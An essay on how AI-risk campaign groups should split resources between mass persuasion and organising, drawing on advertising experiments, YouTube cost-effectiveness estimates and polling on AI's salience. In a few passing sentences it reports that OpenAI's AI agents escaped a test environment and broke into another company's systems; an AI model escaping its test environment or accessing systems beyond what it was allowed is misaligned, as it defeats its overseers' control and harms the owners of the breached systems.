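# Public Persuasion or Organising: How an AI-Risk Movement Should Spend Its Resources

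## What exactly is the choice between persuasion and organising?

Since 2023 a handful of campaign groups, most of them in Europe and the United States, have been trying to get governments to limit the development of dangerous artificial intelligence. They are much smaller than the companies they oppose, so how they spend their limited money matters. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a network of pro-AI political funds started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The campaign groups can try to change what the public thinks through video, advertising, books and the press. They can recruit and train volunteers who lobby, meet and protest. Or they can hire professional staff to talk to politicians, with little public involvement.

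The movement fears superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. It argues that companies are racing to build such a system before anyone knows how to control it, and that an uncontrolled one could overpower governments or kill everyone. Some people inside the companies share this fear. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI models in line with what people want, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a post quoted by Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

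Many campaigners want to pause development of the most capable AI systems, usually through an international agreement. Others want a narrower measure. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti asks governments to ban superintelligence everywhere but let other AI development continue. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers, thinks slowing the race would not be enough to reduce the danger.

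### Five kinds of work

Mass persuasion means spending resources on media to change what a large public believes or cares about. One example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book can convince a reader who never meets anyone else who has read it.

Mobilising means getting people who already agree to take a single action. For example, PauseAI, an international volunteer network, has an email tool that lets a supporter send a personalised message to a politician in under a minute. Organising, which is slower, means recruiting people into lasting groups and training them to lead and act together. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe how this works in Germany. A full-time volunteer travels to a new city, plans a first event with residents and helps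 them hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call with the other groups, and the national branch tries to keep it running if its leader has to leave.

Protest makes supporters visible to politicians, companies and reporters. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in February 2026. Onlookers cannot tell whether a crowd like that came from mobilising, which may bring together strangers who saw the same post, or from organising, which may bring out groups that have worked together for a year.

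In direct briefing, professional staff meet lawmakers, explain the risk and ask for their public support. ControlAI, for example, has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both American parties. Jane McAlevey, a union organiser who wrote about how movements win, classed such work as "advocacy", along with that of pollsters and communications firms. In a passage from her 2016 book *No Shortcuts*, excerpted in the Agricultural Justice Project's *Advocacy, Mobilizing, & Organizing*, she grants that advocacy got seat belts into cars but thinks it does badly against serious concentrations of power, because it makes no use of large numbers of people.

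### Why a petition is usually not organising

Mobilising and organising are easy to confuse because both bring people to meetings and generate a lot of email. Political scientist Hahrie Han's 2014 book, as quoted in Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, defines mobilising as "strategies intended to activate people already motivated for action." Organising also tries to change the people who take part, by giving them more skill and more reason to continue.

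In an interview in Scholars Strategy Network's *Organizing for Leadership* (2021), Han gives the example of two environmental groups that both wanted letters in local newspapers. One built a template that let supporters type in their name, pick a paper from a list and click. The other paired volunteers from the same community to write a letter together. The template presumably produced more letters per hour of staff time, but working in pairs helped volunteers get to know each other, and Han found that people stay in activism largely out of commitment to one another.

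An online petition about AI, or an email tool, works like the template. The people who use it already agree, act alone and learn nothing new, and a week later the group has a longer list but no more leaders. Both tools can still help a group find people to recruit. Han told Good Authority, a political science site, that a good email to the right list can now bring in a thousand signatures in hours, where canvassers once needed weeks.

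Whether a petition counts as organising depends on how it is used, though. In Current Affairs' *Jane McAlevey on How To Organize for Power* (2019), McAlevey describes her own practice of circulating petitions by hand, without computers, among hospital nurses who know that management will read the names. She wants 950 of 1,000 nurses to sign. The first attempt may take seven weeks, and the aim is to cut that to three days. Such a petition is organising because, by the end, the organisers know which nurses their colleagues will follow, and the colleagues have practised taking a risk together.

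McAlevey's standard is stricter than Han's in that it requires organisers to seek out people who are undecided or hostile. In her view, a group that holds open meetings and works with whoever comes is only collecting the self-selected. PauseAI would do poorly on that test, because most of its volunteers seem to have been worried before they joined. It does better on Han's, because it trains them. The definition of organising above follows Han's, which fits what AI-risk groups are trying to do.

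Han also found that the most successful groups both mobilised and organised. Those that only mobilised lacked depth, and those that only organised lacked breadth. So the choice between persuasion and organising is about how much of each to do.

A constituency is a body of voters that politicians can identify and expect to act on an issue. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, not which side they take. Someone may tell a pollster that AI development should stop but choose a candidate based on rents. The marginal return is what the next dollar or hour achieves, which can differ from the average so far. Suppose a group has spent $1 million training 100 organisers, at $10,000 each. If the next $100,000 would train only two more, each would cost $50,000, and a donor should use that figure, not the average, to decide whether to give.

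In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people or places to receive a message or contact, then compare outcomes. Han ran several with campaign organisations. People became more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when an organisation treated them more as a friend would, by responding to their goals and referring to a shared past. These results concern participation and don't show whether any law changed.

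### Who does what

Most of the groups do more than one kind of work, though each favours one. The persuaders include video makers, such as Rob Miles, and the writers Yudkowsky and Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute also writes policy. In May 2026 the institute proposed a draft agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

ControlAI leans towards briefing. It drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). But its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, is written for the general public and has a prominent "take action" button, so ControlAI also persuades and mobilises.

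Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 by setting up a chat server. It is now a federation of more than fifteen national groups, led by Maxime Fournes. It leans towards organising, and runs protests, email campaigns and the occasional briefing. It publicly demands a pause under a binding treaty. Newcomers often don't realise that PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, as long as they accept its proposals.

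Stop the AI Race, one of two newer groups that lean towards protest, wants a treaty between Washington and Beijing. Its founder, Michaël Trazzi, is a filmmaker who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025. The group drew about 150 people to OpenAI's headquarters on 14 November 2026 and had announced rallies in some 20 cities, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), a Greek news report based on Agence France-Presse. It uses protest partly as a means of persuasion. Before an earlier rally, an organiser said "we need a groundswell of public support", according to KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026).

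Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the British group Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. It calls for citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops, and it ran the February march with PauseAI. Stop AI is more radical. Its founders wanted the kind of civil resistance that PauseAI forbids, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026).

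da Rui and Fournes sort the field differently, using a scheme by the movement strategist Bill Moyer in which a movement needs citizens, change agents, reformers and rebels. Communicators help to make citizens, ControlAI is a reformer, and PauseAI is the change agent that organises the citizens. They call the scheme a rule of thumb. It also happens to leave PauseAI with a job that nobody else is doing, which is convenient in an appeal for funds.

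### How the argument began

For years most people who worried about AI risk took jobs in AI companies, government or think tanks and pushed for caution out of public view, an approach known as the inside game. In 2023 Elmore argued that the field was using only half of the available methods. ChatGPT had made the subject respectable, she wrote, and polls already found majorities of Americans in favour of a pause. She argued that public pressure would protect politicians against the industry lobby and make moderate proposals look safer. Public pressure would also require different skills from research, so the two would not compete for staff. She admitted there was a serious danger that if only one party took up the slogan, the other might come to hate it.

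Some readers replied that governments were starting to listen and that a more adversarial tone could put them off. In September 2025, the researcher Anton Leicht raised a related objection, which Transformer reported. He argued that a mass movement would probably be taken over by people with crude or misguided proposals and would confuse the debate.

Elmore used "advocacy" to mean any work that brings in the public, including letters, protests, public writing and opinion polls. This is almost the opposite of McAlevey's sense. Elmore was arguing against the inside game, and while hardly anyone was doing outside work, there was little point in asking which kind of outside work should get the money.

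There are two views about what the AI-risk movement lacks, and one is that it lacks clear public communication. In 2026, some supporters of a grassroots movement were still complaining that the field had produced many papers but very little that ordinary people could follow, with the Yudkowsky and Soares book one of the few exceptions. Around June 2026, da Rui and Fournes argued instead that several groups already explain the danger clearly and policy experts already have proposals. In their view, the movement lacks an organised constituency, without which politicians who agree have no reason to act.

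Their main example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI's position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. I am not sure the example proves

 as much as they want it to. A successful advertising campaign might also have given her public support. The two diagnoses do make different predictions, though. If few people have heard the argument, newly trained organisers will struggle to find recruits. If many are worried already, another video adds little, and the limit is how many newcomers the groups can absorb. PauseAI says newcomers already arrive faster than it can take them in, but that is its own account.

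### What would count as winning

Success here means binding limits on dangerous AI, set by a law or treaty that governments can enforce. By late 2026 the campaigners had made little progress towards this. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills like this, which individual members bring without government backing, rarely become law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed a ban, but President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. At the end of November Burnham promised to seek an agreement on AI among the G20 countries (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026), but the summit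 where they would sign it is a year away.

Seventy signatures are worth having, but they are still a proxy, which groups count because they can't yet measure what they want. Video makers count views, PauseAI counts members and emails, and protest groups count turnout. Each measure suits the work of the group that reports it, but nobody knows how to convert one into another, such as how many viewer-minutes (one minute of video watched by one person) equal one trained volunteer.

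Proxies can also grow without any progress towards the goal. Han points to Occupy, whose supporters camped in public squares across the United States for months without changing any policy on inequality. McAlevey complains that activists forget to compare their support with the size of the whole group. If 98% of votes favour a strike but only 35% of the nurses voted, about a third of the nurses have backed it. Likewise, a march of 300 people was very small for London, even though it was a record for an AI safety protest.

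Even real progress is hard to credit to anyone. Sobel introduced his bill after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. ControlAI had a draft ready, and the incidents gave lawmakers a reason to look at it, but no one knows how much each contributed.

Campaigners have to rely on proxies, because a treaty happens at most once and can't be randomly assigned in an experiment. A signature that carries some risk for the signer, such as a nurse's on a sheet her manager will read, predicts what she will do next better than a click does. An AI-risk group could run a similar test by asking its members to visit their representatives within three days and counting how many go.

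## How far does mass communication change minds, and at what price?

A video maker who counts views is assuming that some viewers change their minds. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from American elections, because campaigns there spend enormous sums on persuasion and have let researchers test it. The evidence is discouraging. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) argued that the best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising change Americans' choice of candidate is zero.

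Researchers first pooled 40 field experiments from general elections and found an average effect of zero. Working America, a group that canvasses voters, then ran nine new experiments with their advice, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect was again zero.

Campaigns did persuade voters in two rare situations. In the first, a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked unusually hard to find voters who might be open to persuasion. In the second, a campaign contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect decayed. A group that shows people an advert about AI and surveys them the next morning is in the second situation, so much of the effect it measures will probably fade.

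Persuasion is more promising in the first situation. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) described how Working America used early experiments to learn which kinds of voters it could persuade. Those voters stayed persuadable up to election day. In one state, using the experiments to choose whom to talk to won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition.

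### Why testing beats theory

*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on a much larger archive of 146 experiments, in which 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns tested 617 real adverts from the 2018 and 2020 elections on more than 500,000 people. The campaigns used a company called Swayable, which assigned people at random to see an advert or not, then asked how they would vote. The researchers analysed the whole archive, so campaigns could not leave out adverts that had failed.

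The average advert moved vote choice by about two percentage points in the 2018 races and about one point in 2020, when the effect was slightly smaller in the presidential contest than in the others. Five entries in the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct numbers in the article, though none changes a conclusion, so the round figures are the safest to remember.

Adverts can shift opinion by one or two points in a survey and still have roughly no effect at the ballot box. Survey participants are shown the advert and answer a minute later, while voters at home may leave the room and have weeks to forget it. Hewitt and colleagues expect the effects to be much smaller outside the survey. The evidence for an effect of roughly zero is also limited, since Kalla and Broockman's collection included only one published field experiment on candidates' television advertising.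 Other research finds that television advertising has small effects on each person, which can add up to matter in a close race if a campaign buys a lot of it.

Adverts were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average, but Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which would do better. They tested common theories, such as that adverts work better when they are negative, offer new facts, stir up anger or use testimonials. Each theory received at most limited support, and the features associated with success in 2018 were not associated with it in 2020. Their review reports that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) also found little sign that the messenger, sponsor or tone affected how persuasive presidential adverts were.

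AI-risk groups argue a lot about whether a video should be frightening or hopeful, and whether it should mention extinction. These results suggest that a group would learn more by making two versions and testing both than by arguing for another month. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a campaign benefited from spending over 10% of its media budget on such tests.

How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. In a general election most voters already know which party they prefer, and an advert has to overcome that preference. Opinions about superintelligence are newer and less tied to party, so they are probably easier to change, and an opponent's advert could probably change them back.

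### Opinion and attention

Even a lasting change of opinion may be the wrong thing to spend money on, since polls already showed majority support for a pause in 2023. Suppose that 60 people in 100 agree with a campaign and an advert raises this to 61. Politicians are unlikely to notice the increase, but they might notice if the original 60 started raising the subject at work and asking candidates about it.

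Agenda-setting means raising the salience of a subject, usually through the press. It needs to be measured separately from vote choice. The election experiments asked people which candidate they would choose, and the answers don't show how much an advert got people discussing its subject, whether or not it changed any votes.

Attention also depends on events that campaigners don't control, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. A group can prepare for such events by having a message and a way to reach people ready. View counts from a quiet month are a poor guide to how useful that preparation would be.

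### What a minute of attention costs

Most AI-risk groups do not publish what their communication costs per person reached. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to estimate this for YouTube channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025). They wanted an equivalent of GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Manifund, the funding platform through which Abramovitch makes grants, is not a neutral party. Chen noted in his introduction that AI safety videos were among its most popular projects and that it might fund more of them.

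Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. To get it, they multiply six numbers:

views × length in minutes × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

They then divide by what the channel cost. The first three numbers give plain viewer-minutes. Abramovitch collected views and lengths with a script and asked creators for their own data. Where they didn't supply any, he usually assumed the average viewer watched 33% of a video. He counted the value of unpaid work as a cost and subtracted any income from adverts and sponsors.

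The other three numbers are judgements:

- The audience factor is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence or money. In principle it could reach a billion if the only viewer were the US president.
- The fidelity factor compares a minute of the video with an average minute by Robert Miles, whose videos explain AI safety. If you would give up two minutes of a video to have someone watch one minute of Miles, it scores 0.5.
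- The message factor runs from -1 to 1, and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread. Abramovitch's example is someone who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety and thinks "pause AI" is half as valuable. That person would give a video about a pause 0.5.

Good channels came out at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, or two and a half to five hours. Abramovitch compared this with three alternatives. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and paying YouTube to promote an existing video would buy about 8. A 30-second advert at the 2025 Super Bowl, at $8 million for 120 million American viewers, would also buy about 8, or 24 if an American viewer counts as three average people.

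These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 150 to 300 that makes YouTube look like a great bargain includes the quality factors, while the 10 and both of the 8s are plain minutes. The Super Bowl figures also give a rough price for changing a mind. If the advert shifted one viewer in a hundred, as it might in a survey, each would cost just under $7. If nine-tenths of them had drifted back a month later, the rest would have cost nearly $70 each. Both figures leave out the cost of making the advert, and on Kalla and Broockman's estimate, there might be no viewers who stayed persuaded.

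### One channel, worked through

Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos. He put the cost at $1 million, assuming Miles had worked for ten years at $100,000 a year. On those figures, a dollar bought 31.6 raw viewer-minutes, about four times what it would buy in paid promotion.

The audience factor was 12, and the fidelity factor is 1 by definition because Miles's videos are the standard. If the message factor is also 1, each dollar bought about 380 quality-adjusted minutes, mostly because of the audience factor.

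Abramovitch got the 12 partly by asking about 50 people to name AI-safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But he asked mostly at two social gatherings in San Francisco, which he acknowledged biased the sample. He also said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami.

That is reasonable for someone who wants to recruit researchers, but a movement that wants laws could well prefer the developer, who probably votes and whose representative in Congress would like his support. The movement would also set different message factors, giving a video that calls for a pause a 1 rather than a 0.5. It would have to redo the ranking from the start before using it to decide which channels to fund.

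Miles replied with his own data. He thought he had received only about $300,000. His channel's actual watch time was 46 million minutes, and Abramovitch had left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computing channel, which added 97 million more. He calculated that the estimate had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up, which seems fair. But even with the full $1 million, the corrected minutes would make the channel about four times as cost-effective as first reported.

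Other estimates varied as much. Michaël Trazzi, now of Stop the AI Race, was posting interview clips on TikTok. Abramovitch estimated that they earned 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi calculated about 160 from his own records, even after accepting a higher figure for his costs. Abramovitch also scored the clips' quality at 0.1, while Trazzi scored it at 1, after a commenter persuaded him to lower it from 2. Together, these differences make Trazzi's estimate of quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar almost 100 times Abramovitch's.

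### Which channels did best?

AI Species and The Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their videos, did best in Abramovitch's ranking, along with well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations came eighth. It had the most views but had also spent $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. Doom Debates, a debate show, came third from bottom.

Michael Dickens, a commenter, thought that viewer-minutes favoured long videos, because the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. He recalculated the ranking by views per dollar, then made another that gave weight to both views and minutes.

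| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank when minutes count too |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 3 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 8 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 |

The table repeats errors in the underlying data. Trazzi pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole channel, which includes some very popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast alone had about a million views. If it cost $500,000, it got 2 views per dollar and belongs near the bottom of the table.

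Abramovitch defended counting minutes watched. He would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over 100 million watching for two minutes, because he doubted that anyone had ever acted on a one-minute video. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, agreed, noting that advertisers pay perhaps 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for one of a long video. He chose not to make short clips because their creators are notoriously bad at getting viewers to buy anything or join a chat server, let alone a protest.

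Another commenter took the opposite view and thought that almost nobody acts on any video, even a very good half-hour one. He argued that a short clip could still introduce millions of people to the subject, and that the app would then show them more like it. His argument is about attention rather than opinion, and it can't be tested by counting viewer-minutes.

### Would the next dollar do as well?

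Abramovitch acknowledged measuring average returns, whereas a donor needs to know the marginal return. The difference could be large because the ranking covers channels that people had heard of. As one commenter noted, an estimate of the value of funding videos in general would also have to count the creators who started and failed.

The estimate is nonetheless already attracting money. Mox, one of the San Francisco venues where Abramovitch had asked people about their favourite YouTubers, announced a paid three-month fellowship for twenty new video makers. It based the pitch on a return of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, which it called "remarkable efficiency". But on average, twenty beginners will not do as well as the channels used to calculate that figure. One or two might do much better, as tends to happen on YouTube, but most will probably do worse.

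AI in Context is a good example of how much audiences can vary from one film to the next. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours started the channel in 2025, and its first major film, about a scenario in which AI escapes human control, had drawn 8.9 million views by the end of the year. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post, a member of the team warned that the next film would probably do less well. It drew 2.7 million views and cost slightly more. That is still a very large audience, but a donor who had used the first film to predict the second would have overestimated its views about threefold.

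The method can also undervalue small channels. The host of Doom Debates complained that it compares one show's first year with another's tenth. Abramovitch had refused to count future growth because every creator would have claimed it.

### Viewers who do something

A more basic objection is that viewer-minutes are only a proxy. One commenter compared using them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch largely agreed, writing that the real aim is to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government.

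Trazzi accepted that claim in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) and argued that, if action is the aim, the best creator was not on the list. In May 2025 a little-known channel called Siliconversations released a video about how quickly viewers could email their representatives about AI, using a tool built by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got about 18 times as many views but, from what Trazzi had heard from both groups, produced far fewer emails.

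Trazzi thinks the difference came from the request. Siliconversations spent the whole video asking viewers to send an email, while other videos discuss AI risk in general and put a link underneath. He proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who take the requested action, instead of counting minutes watched.

His comparison is not an experiment. People who follow a small channel may be keener than the 1.4 million who came across a cartoon, and a larger audience might respond less. The comparison also measures only mobilising. Even then, 2,000 emails would be fewer than five for each member of the US House of Representatives. Paying creators for each email would lead them to design videos to produce emails.

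Trazzi saw part of this problem. A video might be the first step towards a career change that takes years, and counting clicks would miss that. He described learning about the AI 2027 scenario from a podcast, then the full text, then two videos, which makes it hard to say which deserves the credit. He would rather compare videos that do the same job, such as introducing newcomers or prompting action, and fund whichever job is limiting the others.

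The example in his post most useful to a movement choosing between persuasion and organising is one he mentions in passing. He reports that a podcast interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led many people to sign up for PauseAI. If that is typical, persuasion and organising don't really compete, because video supplies the recruits for organising. PauseAI could check by asking each new member where they first heard of it and seeing who is still active six months later. A channel that brought in 50 lasting volunteers would be more useful to it than one that brought in 2,000 emails.

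By Trazzi's figures, his most popular TikTok clip had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people watched to the end, and about 11,000, fewer than one viewer in a hundred, followed him, even though following takes a single tap.

### Messages about AI risk

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public through the traditional press, surveys people who have read or watched its material and counts how many change their minds about whether AI could cause human extinction. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post, its founder gave an average conversion rate of 22%, which he described as persistent. He put the total at about 1.8 million people and the cost at one dollar for 254 minutes of reading or viewing.

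A rate of 22% is more than ten times what the average political advert achieved in Swayable's surveys. Part of the gap may be real, because many people had never thought about extinction from AI and a single article could give them their first opinion on it. But the Observatory was evaluating its own work, and people who have just read an article on a danger can easily guess which answer the surveyor hopes for. The total is even less reliable, because it applies the rate to audience estimates based mostly on newspaper circulation. The founder admits these estimates may be too high, and people who buy a newspaper don't read every page.

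A second measurement comes from *AI Basics: Thrills or Chills?*, an interactive video workshop whose maker has used it with audiences at Cornell, Cambridge and the UK Cabinet Office. At the start, about 10% of participants rank the AI revolution as equal in importance to the evolution of humans, and by the end about 40% do. The maker collected these figures himself and says he isn't impartial. Participants gave their second answer at the end of the session, so the figures don't show what they would say a month later. Thinking that AI is important also doesn't imply wanting to limit it, since an investor in AI companies might give the same answer.

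A group could run a proper test without much difficulty by showing its video to a random half of a survey panel, then asking both halves the same questions that day and again a month later. The difference between the halves on the first day would show the video's immediate effect, and the difference a month later would show how much of it lasts. A question about which issues people care about most would distinguish a change in salience from a change in opinion.

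Books are harder to judge. Abramovitch planned to give reading more weight than viewing because it takes more effort, and he put a typical book at about 1,000 minutes. At that length, 30,000 people who finished *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have spent about as much time on it as he first credited to Miles's whole channel. But the book's place on the bestseller lists shows only that people bought it. Some buyers will have agreed with it already, and some will not have read it. Reviews and author interviews can also spread a book's ideas to people who never open it, and neither sales nor reading time would measure that.

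### When the other side buys the adverts

In 2026 groups backed by AI companies spent $27 million on a single congressional primary in Manhattan. The result cannot show whether such spending works, because nobody can know how the district would have voted without the adverts, which is why researchers run experiments. Counting how many of the industry's candidates won in November has the same flaw, and the count would also include candidates who were going to win anyway, since political funds often back them.

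Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero applies to general elections, so it doesn't settle the matter either. In a primary the candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party and an advert may tell them something they will use. If advertising about AI can decide any contest, it is most likely to be a primary. Even then, the spending might mainly affect politicians, who may avoid the subject for fear of being targeted next.

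Testing adverts won't make up for a smaller budget. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a better advert is worth most to the side that can afford to show it to the most people, so experiments increase the richer side's advantage. If an AI-risk group finds an advert twice as persuasive as the industry's but can pay to show it to only a hundredth as many voters, it will still change far fewer votes.

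## Why can a cause with majority support keep losing?

Most Americans already worry about AI, but few rank it among the issues that matter most to them. The figures on worry in the table below come from Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), the Associated Press-NORC survey reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The figures on priority come from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and a voter poll published by the news site Puck (2026).

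| Worried about AI, or want it regulated | Put AI among their most important issues |
|---|---|
| Fox News, May: 77% of voters call federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent | Puck, July: 2% of voters call AI the biggest issue facing the country, and 4% put it first or second |
| Los Angeles Times, October: 64% of adults say AI is developing too fast | Pew Research Center, October: 44% of voters call AI very important to their vote, which places it 11th of 16 issues |
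| The Pulse of NH, October: 57% of adults say AI is bad for society | |

The 4% and the 44% are so far apart because the polls asked different questions. Pew asked about each issue separately, so a voter could call all sixteen very important. Puck made voters choose, and 45% of them put the cost of living first or second. Since people get only one vote for each office, Puck's question is probably closer to what a politician wants to know. AI rose only from 3% in Puck's April poll (2026) to 4% in July, though the July poll may have missed much of the reaction to the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer.

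Suppose a member of Congress has 300,000 voters. On these figures, about 231,000 of them think AI regulation is urgent, but only 6,000 think AI is the country's biggest problem. Many of those 6,000 will vote for or against her party whatever she does about AI, so she might lose a thousand or two votes by ignoring the subject. She knows the industry could fund a campaign against her, and that could lose her more.

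Congressional staff seem to understand this. In April, only 6% of the senior staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) named AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. They were about right, as the economy came first and the state of democracy second when CBS News (2026) asked voters in November for their most important issue.

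### What the majority wants

The worry in the left-hand column also differs somewhat from the worry that AI-risk groups have. In the poll that The Pulse of NH carried, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, while 33%, a large minority, saw a high risk of human extinction. The fear of losing work is also growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, Gallup, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

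Support also shrinks when pollsters ask about the remedies campaigners want. In a Fox News poll in May, voters favoured coordinating with other countries on AI regulation by only 51% to 49%, a weak base of support for a treaty, and six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted to stop it completely, partly because they thought the country had to stay ahead of China.

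So a politician could pass rules on layoffs and children's chatbots, leave superintelligence alone, and reasonably say she had done what the public asked. Some apparent defeats of a majority cause may be defeats of a minority cause described with the same word. Polls that ask about a pause in general terms, without mentioning a treaty or China, tend to hide this difference in support.

### The member of parliament who agreed

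da Rui and Fournes have a different explanation, which they give through a story about an imaginary member of the European Parliament. An expert from ControlAI briefs her well, and she more or less believes him. Then she does nothing. Speaking up would set her against an industry that her government hopes to attract, while her colleagues wait to see who turns out to be wrong. Besides, her constituents write to her about other things, and she assumes they would mention AI if it really mattered to them.

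They then imagine the same meeting six months later, after many constituents have told her that they care about AI and will remember it at the next election. The expert's case is no better, but it is now politically safe for her to agree with it in public.

Da Rui and Fournes describe Saskia Bricmont's answer at the Brussels conference in two ways. In one passage she asked for more public support. In another, an unnamed member, presumably also Bricmont, "could not act without public support", which is a much stronger claim. It is also easy for a politician to tell an advocate that they would help if voters were behind them, since saying so pleases the advocate and commits the politician to nothing.

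The general argument, which doesn't depend on her, is that private concern puts "virtually no pressure" on a representative if nobody organises it, while the industry's pressure is concentrated and well funded. da Rui and Fournes borrow from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who thought that leaders notice a movement when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. An opinion poll can show numbers but not commitment, because answering a pollster takes little effort and the politician never learns who answered.

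This also lets them answer people who fear that a mass movement would bury politicians in badly written letters. They say the experts make the argument, and the letters only have to show that voters care enough to write. I think they are right about letters, but the same reasoning counts against PauseAI's own email tool. If a letter impresses a politician because it took effort, a message that took under a minute should impress her much less, particularly once she has received two hundred similar ones.

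### Does opinion move policy by itself?

Political scientists and sociologists have studied for decades whether public opinion has much effect on laws when no group takes it up. If unorganised concern exerts no pressure, the effect should be small, but on the whole their findings are less clear-cut.

*The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), a review by the sociologist Paul Burstein, found that opinion affected policy about three-quarters of the times that researchers had measured the relationship. The effect was stronger on salient issues, and it generally remained after researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. On this evidence, voters can influence governments without anyone organising them. But Burstein warned against generalising, because researchers tend to study issues that pollsters often ask about, which are usually ones the public already cares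 about. His findings may therefore not apply to an issue that 4% of voters put first or second.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a far gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions that asked Americans about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002, then checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income and scored the positions of powerful interest groups. When they put all of these into one statistical model, the views of the affluent and of interest groups predicted what the government did, but the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect.

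Critics found two main problems. First, the middle and the affluent usually wanted the same things, which left little evidence for separating their influence. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the model could therefore miss real influence by average citizens. Second, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found in the same data that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. Such a slight advantage does not suggest that ordinary opinion counts for nothing. Still, average citizens often get what they want because richer people want it too.

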